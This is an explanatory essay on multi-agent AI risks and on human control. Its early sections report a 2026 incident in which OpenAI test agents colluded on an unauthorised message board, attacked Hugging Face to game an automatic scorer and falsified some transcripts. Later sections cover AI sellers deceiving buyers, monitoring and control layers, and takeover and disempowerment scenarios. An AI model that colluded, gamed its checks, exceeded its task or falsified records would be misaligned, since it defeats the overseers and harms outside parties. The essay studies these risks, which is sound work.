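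Agents collude when they cooperate against the interests of the people they serve or of outsiders. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 how collusion can arise without communication. They let simple pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market, where each could see the others' past prices. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Sellers using these programs would have benefited from the high prices, so they would have had little reason to intervene. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that agents could similarly learn to coordinate on other harmful strategies.

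### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a large group of agents cooperated against the wishes of their developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

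METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, traced the attack to a fault in the test. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in.

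A conspiracy of 700 people would be hard to hold together, because some would leave the work to others and some would tell the authorities. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents did not leave the work to others. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Refusals were rare, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post of the findings, describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

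The incident is strong evidence that separate agents may not check one another. It is weaker evidence about AIs from rival companies, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI research model and nearly all the others were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they responded so readily to requests. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such training would become common because teams of agents are useful. If so, developers will also have to teach agents when to refuse to cooperate.

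Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months of the report, agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, and could then bring newer models into it. One reader's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating and hiding information helped them do that. If so, a long-term plot is less likely, but the agents are no better at policing each other, since most of them helped other agents misbehave.

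What METR could establish was also limited. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the cuts it points out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators had only six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records.

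### When nobody is responsible

Suppose one company's agent compiles a list of customers, a second company's agent writes to them, and a third's collects their payments. Together they commit a fraud that no owner ordered. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands", because no single agent or owner may be fully responsible for the outcome. They suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a whole. But unless the law requires it, a temporary group of agents with different owners lacks a company's registered name and money to pay damages, so liability is harder to use in the way Buterin proposes.

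Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations according to who can act:

- **One organisation governs all the agents.** It can change or stop any of them.
- **Several organisations share a platform with agreed rules.** Each can control its own agents but needs the others' cooperation to control the whole system.
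- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority exists, and protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

The July incident began in the first situation, which should be the easiest to control. OpenAI ran all the agents and could have stopped them, but it did not prevent them from working together or attacking another company. If the agents had belonged to a thousand different owners, investigators would also have had to obtain a thousand sets of records.

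### Patchwork AGI

Cooperation between agents could also produce abilities that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of networked, narrower agents that together have general intelligence, though none of them has it alone.

For example, several agents could produce a financial report together. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. Extending this to thousands of agents with different skills and tools would give the network a much wider range of abilities. Common standards that let agents find, hire and communicate with each other make this easier. People could also be part of the network, for example by doing physical jobs for agents that set the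 goals.

A patchwork AGI might have no recognisable launch. Developers usually test one model at a time, and every agent in the network could pass as safe because it lacked some important skill. No company would necessarily see all the connections. The network's abilities could grow gradually, or jump when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would watch for several signs:

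- Groups of agents regularly solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents form a stable, closely connected group that keeps working together, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".
- A group suddenly becomes better at solving problems while also gathering more computing power and other resources.

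The first sign appeared in a narrow form in July. METR judged that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, though all of these milestones concerned cheating on one test. A regulator who had tested only one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

### Do single models make the patchwork unnecessary?

Part of the case for patchwork AGI has weakened. *Distributional AGI Safety* pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. As of late 2026, single models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A financial report doesn't require four specialist AIs if one model can find the filings, extract the figures and analyse them.

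Evidence also suggests that combining different models helps less than one might expect. On a mixture of tests, Chen's best single model scored 92.3%, while choosing the right model for every question would have scored 96.7%. Four automatic systems for choosing between models captured at most 9% of that gain. One of them, itself a language model, sent every question to the best single model. Gains could still be larger on long projects, where agents divide the work instead of competing to answer one question. But even there, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, and notes that a single agent is sometimes better.

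The argument from cost has held up better. A company does not need the most expensive model to sort its invoices, so cheap specialised models may stay in use however good the best model becomes. Using many agents also saves time, because each can work on a different part of a problem. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that leading companies were already running several copies of a model on the same task.

The first AGI therefore now seems more likely to be a single model, or many copies of one, than a patchwork of limited specialists. The safety problem remains, because a team of strong agents can still do things that none of its members can do alone. Copies may also be more dangerous than specialists if they share flaws and cooperate easily.

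### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

Market design, the outermost technical layer, sets the conditions for how agents deal with each other. Agents would trade in a controlled environment with limited access to the internet, banks and vital infrastructure. Each would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved harmfully. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity when it surged. Agents would also pay for costs they imposed on others, for example by filling a shared database with duplicates. Vaid's experiments suggest that the market should also wait until work passes hidden tests before marking it as accepted, because a mistaken acceptance encourages others to cheat.

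Individual agents would also have to meet safety standards before entering. They would need to follow their owners' intentions, resist manipulation by other agents, and stop when an authorised person told them to. Testing agents one at a time would not be enough to show that they meet these standards. The main model in Vaid's study cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone, and an inspector who saw only that result would have badly misjudged its behaviour in a team.

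Monitoring is meant to catch what the first two layers miss. Independent overseers would watch for collusion and unusual concentrations of resources, keeping some of their measures secret so that agents could not stay just below the limits. They would also stage attacks on the market and keep detailed records for investigating failures. The July incident shows how hard monitoring could be, because there was far too much activity for people to read, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified.

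Outside regulation would determine who was liable for a group's actions and limit how much computing power and influence any group could gather. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and international agreements would aim to prevent safe havens. Tomašev and colleagues admit that parts of this system would have to be central, and that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture them. Someone who wanted many AIs in order to avoid a central authority would still have to trust whoever ran the identity register and the emergency stop.

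The four layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each layer misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But the market's judges, monitors and testers may be AIs built on the same base models as the traders. If a shared blind spot hides 2% of attacks from every layer, at least 200 in 10,000 get through. Using different models for different jobs would help, as would simple limits that do not depend on an AI's judgement, such as a spending cap.

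### Could agent markets stay insulated?

Fully insulating a market from the outside world would make it useless, since its agents could not book a hotel or pay a supplier. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, because every useful connection is also a way for harm to get out. Having people approve important actions helps only while there are few such actions. If a market handled 1,000 transactions a second and sent one in a thousand to a person for a two-minute check, it would need 120 people checking at all times.

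In *Virtual Agent Economies*, the same team (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will join the existing economy with little insulation unless people deliberately build barriers. No company can create those barriers alone, because its rivals' agents would still be free to deal with everyone. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects some institutions to end up with only agents, where people are too slow or expensive to compete.

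Financial markets offer a more hopeful example. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. These pauses have survived in a very competitive industry because they apply to every trader, and nobody can trade on an exchange without following its rules.

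Insulation could work in the same way wherever agents have to use a system that someone controls. Banks and payment companies could require every agent to have a known owner and a spending limit, and could freeze payments when something went wrong. This would protect people from many frauds and financial crashes. It would do much less against agents that write software, persuade people or break into computers, because they can cause harm without making a payment.

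## What does competition do to human control?

People could lose control of a world with many AIs even if every AI obeyed its owner. Suppose firms, armies and governments each hand decisions to their own obedient AI because rivals who do so get ahead. Together they may build a world that nobody can steer. This would be a coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly but the outcome is worse for everyone.

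### A delegation game

Imagine that 100 firms must each choose whether AI or their own managers should make some decision, such as whom to lend money to. A firm gains 2 units by handing the decision to AI. Each handover also does 10 units of harm to society, perhaps because fewer people then understand lending well enough to spot a mistake, and the 100 firms share this harm equally.

A firm gains 2 by handing over and loses only 0.1 from its own handover, so it ends up 1.9 better off however many other firms do the same. If m others hand over, it gets 2 − 0.1(m + 1) if it joins them and −0.1m if it doesn't.

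| Other firms that hand over | This firm keeps its managers | It hands over | It hands over and pays a charge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 50 | −5 | −3.1 | −5.1 |
| 99 | −9.9 | −8 | −10 |

Without a charge, all 100 firms hand over control and each ends up with a payoff of −8, although each would have had 0 if none had done so. Appeals to responsibility are unlikely to help, because a firm that refuses loses 1.9 and nearly all the benefit of its refusal goes to others.

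With a charge of more than 1.9 per handover, every firm does better by keeping its managers instead, so all of them end up at 0 and nobody pays anything. If some firms would gain much more than others, a charge of 9.9 works better because it equals the harm one handover does to everyone else. A firm that stood to gain 50 would pay it and go ahead, and society would be 40 better off.

The charge also has to apply to every firm. If 20 of the firms are in a country that doesn't impose it, those 20 hand over control and end up at 0, while the other 80 end up at −2. The 80 would probably soon ask their governments to drop the charge.

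Whether AI creates this trap depends on how much harm each handover does to society. If the harm were less than 2, everyone would gain from handing over. If it were more than 200, a firm's own share of the harm would exceed its gain, and it would refuse even without a charge. The trap exists between these values, where the harm is larger than the gain but falls mostly on other people.

### Competition and honesty

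In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this game with AI sellers. They built markets from real tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. On each platform, ten AI agents each wrote the description of one tool and could rewrite it every round. Their only instruction was to get their tool selected more often. Other agents read the descriptions and picked a tool to answer a question, such as how a product ranks among bestsellers. The researchers had already run every tool on every product or account, so they knew which choices would succeed.

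In the study, sellers running on each of the five models began to advertise data that their tools usually failed to return. Under four of the models the exaggeration stayed mild, and buyers succeeded about as often as before. Under the fifth, sellers copied each other's wording until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. Their success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, hardly better than the 28% expected from random choice. The sellers had done what their owners asked, but this harmed buyers. Owners of good tools often lost too, since the best tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share in seven of the ten combinations of model and platform.

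Training an AI to win customers can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models on the messages that simulated customers, voters or social media users preferred. Harmful behaviour became more common in nine of ten comparisons. One model's rate of false claims in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, and its rate of disinformation in social media posts from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. These rates are still low, and the other model's posts became more accurate. The study is good evidence that competition tends to make models less honest, but the effect was fairly small.

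Market rules can reduce the deception that competition encourages. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), adding warranties to a reputation system cut deception to nearly zero among AI sellers facing higher fees or heavy debts. During a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers about as much as they did without warranties. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) says that most research either diagnoses dishonest models or tries to retrain them, and argues for penalties that marketplace operators can impose. Like the charge in the delegation game, a penalty works only if it costs a seller more than lying earns.

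### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not work without people. People have deliberate influence through voting and boycotts, but they also have influence simply because others need them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI that replaced people's work would remove it, even if every AI followed its instructions.

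In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't. People may also stop learning the skills for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take those jobs. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

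Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas. This limited how harmful an idea could be, since a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting people. AI could also test variations of a message much faster than a society can learn to resist it. An early, mostly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that their descriptions entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

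Governments need officials and soldiers, whom obedient AI could replace, but they also need taxpayers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI would be in the same position, and could also use AI to stop protests before they began. The comparison has limits. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, probably because it already had strong institutions, but Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes.

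Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of human control in one area, such as the economy, is more likely to weaken control in others, such as the state, than to be corrected by them. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to repair one area can also create problems in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If it protects them from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever AI had persuaded them to believe.

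Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. The best-supported part of their argument is that governments and companies listen more to people they need. The step from losing influence to losing food and shelter is much more speculative, because people would have to lose their property and legal rights as well as their jobs.

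### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories of how competition could end in human extinction. In one, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because waiting for people slows them down. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs no human input. Goods become so cheap that regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Industry then gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

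Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate as well and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. He calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter which people or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, shutting down one reckless company would achieve little if another took its place, so Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI safer.

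Another of his stories describes a "flash war" in which leaving the final decision to people makes no difference. Two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each threatens all-out retaliation. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically after a false alarm. In the other, officers decide, but they have orders to retaliate and are relying on false information from the faulty system, so the war still happens.

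The production web is flawed as a story about obedient AI, because Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters, so the AIs were never fully aligned with their owners. If they had been, they would have served shareholders who need breathable air. Pollution could still build up, because each company's share of it mostly harms other people. But the shareholders' AIs could warn them about this and help them lobby, sue or bargain as effectively as anyone else.

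### Strategy stealing

Paul Christiano makes a more general version of this optimistic reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose people with aligned AI hold 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds 1%. People's AIs can use any plan that the misaligned AI uses to gain influence. If people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI and equally good at using them, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as it does, and people would keep about 99% of all influence.

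The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

If the assumption holds, people can keep their influence without being useful, as long as they have resources and AI that serves them as well as rival AIs serve other goals. The assumption can fail in several ways.

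Copying the best investor only lets people keep the share of wealth they start with. Someone who lives on wages has little to invest once AI makes their work worthless, so their share would stay close to zero. Large owners may also have options that small ones cannot copy, such as building a chip factory. Even a large starting share may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

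Some goals are also harder to measure than others. Developers can check every day whether an AI has made money, but may have to wait decades to find out whether a child had a good upbringing. It is therefore easier to train AI to make money than to help people live well. Owners who want only money would have the more effective AI and would gain an advantage over everyone else.

People can also lose influence by being cautious. Suppose 1,000 owners start with 1 unit each, and 320 of them make five independent bets, each equally likely to triple their holdings or wipe them out. About ten of them remain, with 243 units each. Together they hold 78% of all units, while the 680 cautious owners still have 1 unit each. The cautious owners could have made the same bets, but 31 out of 32 of them would have ended up with nothing.

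People also need food, clean air and peace, and an AI that needs none of these could threaten them. Many people would rather spend what they have than invest it for influence in the distant future. Others might make bad decisions, and an obedient AI would carry them out. An AI that overruled its owner's mistakes might compete better, but the owner would have less control.

Even where the assumption holds, it protects only people's shares of the total, and the total could still shrink. In the delegation game, every firm copies the best available strategy, which is to delegate. Each firm keeps exactly one hundredth of the total but ends up at −8.

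### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would notice what was happening and fight it. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Countries would also react differently, which makes a single worldwide loss of human control less likely. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI disrupt society enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before powerful AI exists.

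Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but weaker reasons to expect that people would win. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before any revolt began. Differences between countries could make things worse if those with strict rules lose business to the rest.

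Resistance needs leverage. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it has to happen before AI can do their jobs.

### Managing a commons

Some communities have avoided coordination failures by making their own rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared pastures, forests and fisheries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed farmers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers quickly noticed anyone who cheated. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear membership, rules users helped to write, reliable monitoring, and penalties that started small. She also studied fisheries where cooperation failed.

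The companies that train frontier models come closest to these conditions, because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. But outsiders cannot count the decisions a company has handed to AI as easily as a farmer can count a neighbour's cows. Millions of ordinary firms could not monitor each other at all. Firms in an industry such as banking might be able to monitor each other if every firm had to report which decisions people still made.

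Ostrom's communities also had time to learn from their mistakes, since an overgrazed meadow can recover. Similar arrangements for AI would work best where people can still take back decisions they have handed over.

### Bargaining by personal AI agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took no money or effort, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal that suited them all without regulation. In practice, finding each other, negotiating and enforcing a contract is far too much trouble for thousands of people. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), thinks personal AI agents could make it easy. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could set a price for diesel trucks to use their street, and a truck's agent would either pay it or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could quickly form a group and negotiate with a factory. In a programme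 thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia (2026) similarly hopes for agents that negotiate and check agreements as people's faithful representatives.

Bargaining could in principle solve the delegation game. When one firm hands over control, it gains 1.9 and the other 99 lose 9.9 in total, so they could pay that firm any amount between 1.9 and 9.9 not to do it, and everyone would be better off. All 100 firms could also sign a contract that commits them to keeping their managers and takes effect only if every firm signs.

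One firm might then refuse to sign unless the others paid it a lot of money. Krier discusses the same problem among homeowners who could block a new building. He suggests they form a club in which each privately states the lowest payment they would accept. The club makes the developer a single offer, and everyone receives the same price. If the highest demand sets that price, the owner who makes it can gain by asking for more, so Krier is not quite right that owners who ask for too much only risk losing the deal. He would also tax people on the value they claim for their property, which makes exaggeration expensive.

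Someone also has to decide who starts with which rights. If a factory has the right to pollute, residents must pay it to stop, but if residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them for permission to pollute. Poor people might sell their rights cheaply because they need the money. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and suggests vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent. His scheme depends on courts to enforce the deals. He accepts that no outside court can hold a government to its own promises, and that bargaining won't stop someone who wants to release a virus.

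In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested how sellers might respond to such agents. They simulated a car-rental market in which AI models played the customers, their assistants and six sellers. Half the customers received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra. These customers saved $13.70 a day when sellers could not change their terms, but only $8.70 when sellers could, mainly because sellers raised the basic rate. There was no detectable increase in what customers without assistants paid. The simulated customers read the small print on 82% of days, which hardly any real customer does, so the dollar amounts may not carry over to real markets.

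Sellers could also obstruct the assistants. In separate measurements, customers with an assistant cancelled the extra in time on 97% of rentals, but on at most 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone. Personal agents therefore need a right to deal with businesses on their users' behalf. They also need a way to check what other agents tell them, which the buyers in the *Toolflation* experiment lacked. *The Coasean Singularity?* argues that results will also depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. If a platform owns both the shop and the shopper's agent, the agent may not bargain hard.

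Even a perfectly loyal agent would take over the bargaining, which is one more decision that people would no longer make themselves.

### Taxes and shared ownership

A government could also tax AI use and give people some of the money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI companies bill for. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too. Cloud companies would check the token counts.

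Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. This makes their tax a poor substitute for the charge in the delegation game, because a bank that replaced its loan officers with AI would apparently pay nothing. A tax meant to slow handovers to AI would have to apply to businesses, including those that run open-weight models on their own machines and so get no bill from a seller. Irwin and colleagues list taxing such use as an unsolved problem, and it would grow as AI became more decentralised.

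Shared ownership would give people an income from AI even if they had no job, but the public's share would have to be very large. If pay for labour fell from 60% of national income to 10%, a public fund would need more than half of all capital income (50 of the 90 percentage points) to make up the difference. By comparison, if people spent a tenth of national income on AI, a 10% token tax would raise 1% of national income.

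People who lived on payments from such a fund would depend on whoever controlled it, which is the shifted burden Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. A government might find it harder to take away shares that people owned individually, especially if the shares came with votes in the companies. But people who needed money might sell them.

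Timing matters for both taxes and shared ownership. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A fund set up while the state still needs people's work and taxes would at least have voters who could defend it at the start.

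## Does a person working with an AI add anything to the AI alone?

People who live on a dividend depend on whoever pays it. Supporters of merging hope to give people a stronger position. If a person joined to an AI does better than the AI alone, others have a reason to keep people involved. For about a decade, chess seemed to show that a person and an AI together could do better than the AI alone.

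### Chess teams

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. The best-known test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to people, computers and any mixture of them. Grandmasters with strong computers entered, and so did Hydra, a machine built for chess, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. In a 2010 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in getting the programs to examine the right positions. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even strong players who used their computers badly.

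People could help because the programs of that time, though extremely good at calculating the next few moves, were known to misjudge some long-term plans and blocked positions. A person could notice these errors, compare several programs, and spend more computing time on moves the programs rated differently.

The advantage shrank as the programs improved. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that human-computer teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and computers alone won 42, although these totals mean little unless we know how many of each took part. In 2017 a computer playing alone won a freestyle tournament on the website InfinityChess, ahead of every team. One tournament is not enough to date the change exactly, but chess programs have become much stronger since then.

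When a program rarely makes mistakes, a person who overrules it is usually wrong. The person also has little room to improve the result, because a chess game between two players who make no serious mistakes will probably be a draw. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Most work is not like this, so people may keep an advantage in it for longer.

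### Augmentation and synergy

A person and an AI achieve augmentation if they do better together than the person does alone, and synergy if they do better together than either does alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right, an AI gets 90% right, and the doctor using the AI gets 80% right. This is augmentation without synergy, and the patients would have been better off with the AI's answers alone.

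If a doctor diagnoses better with an AI than without it (augmentation), the doctor has a reason to use the AI. But a hospital that cares only about correct diagnoses has a reason to keep the doctor involved only if the two together also do better than the AI alone (synergy). Many studies of AI at work never test the AI alone, so they cannot show whether there was synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. They measured each difference in performance with a statistic called Hedges' g:

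g = J × (average score of the team − average score of the comparison group) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. Dividing by s makes it possible to combine essay marks, diagnoses and completion times.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.61. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, that would be a gain of 5.3 marks. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone.

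Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, the team did worse than the better partner alone by g = 0.35, with a range of 0.18 to 0.52. In the same exam, the team would score 3.5 marks less than that partner. Sometimes the better partner was the person, so the loss does not always mean that people were holding the AI back.

### How far to trust the averages

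The results varied widely between experiments. Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI divided the work. This makes sense because a person who handles only the parts they do well has fewer chances to spoil the AI's work. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not test whether dividing the work caused the improvement, and tasks that are easy to divide may also suit teams in other ways.

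The evidence on synergy comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight with unusual results reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it measures them against whichever partner, human or AI, turned out to score higher. When the two are about equally good, the higher scorer may have been lucky, and a manager would have to choose between them before seeing the scores.

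AI agents did most of the research for the review. They searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another company checked further samples. The researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors.

An earlier review by the same researchers, published in 2024 and based mostly on older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better partner. The ranges overlap and the two reviews cover almost entirely different studies, so the worse figures in the newer review don't show that teamwork is deteriorating. On average, teams using generative AI still do better than people alone, but not better than the better partner alone. The 2026 review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of its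 experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### When a person improves on the AI

Consider a set of yes-or-no questions. The AI answers each one, and a person then decides whether to accept the answer or overrule it. Whenever the person accepts, the team is right if the AI was right. The team can therefore differ from the AI only where the person overrules it, so:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of answers the person fixes − share of answers the person spoils

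The person improves on the AI only by fixing more errors than they introduce. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the final answer never differs from one they both gave. It proves that the two together are then more accurate than either alone exactly when the person is right more often than wrong in the cases where they overrule the AI. If the person is more accurate, the AI's advice must be right more often than wrong in the cases where it changes the person's answer.

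The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. If the AI's accuracy is a, and the person catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overrules a share w of its correct answers, the team's accuracy is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if the person catches 20% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers.

| AI alone | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Person and AI |
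|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 16 | 82.4% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90.2% |
| 95% | 10 | 19 | 94.1% |
| 99% | 2 | 20 | 97.2% |

The person is equally careful in every row but makes the results worse once the AI is more than about 91% accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a person who catches 20% of its errors improves on it only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 500 of its correct answers.

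The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves, because the remaining errors are harder to spot, and people may lose the skill to spot them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of doctors who began routinely using AI during colonoscopies. In the examinations they did without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The finding is disputed, because the patients before and after differed and only 19 doctors took part.

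### Seven medical studies

Campagner and colleagues tested their theory on seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns below show how many of the AI's errors the doctors fixed and how many new errors they introduced, calculated from the published data.

| What the doctors judged | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Fixed | Introduced |
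|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

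AI helped the doctors in all seven studies, but there was synergy only in the three where the doctors had been more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, patients would have been better off if the doctors had always accepted the AI's answer.

Data from Campagner and colleagues suggest that doctors in the four studies without synergy failed mostly by trusting themselves too much. Doctors who were wrong at first kept their answer 66% of the time even though the AI had given them the right one, while those who were right at first gave in to a wrong AI only 14% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead explain the failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

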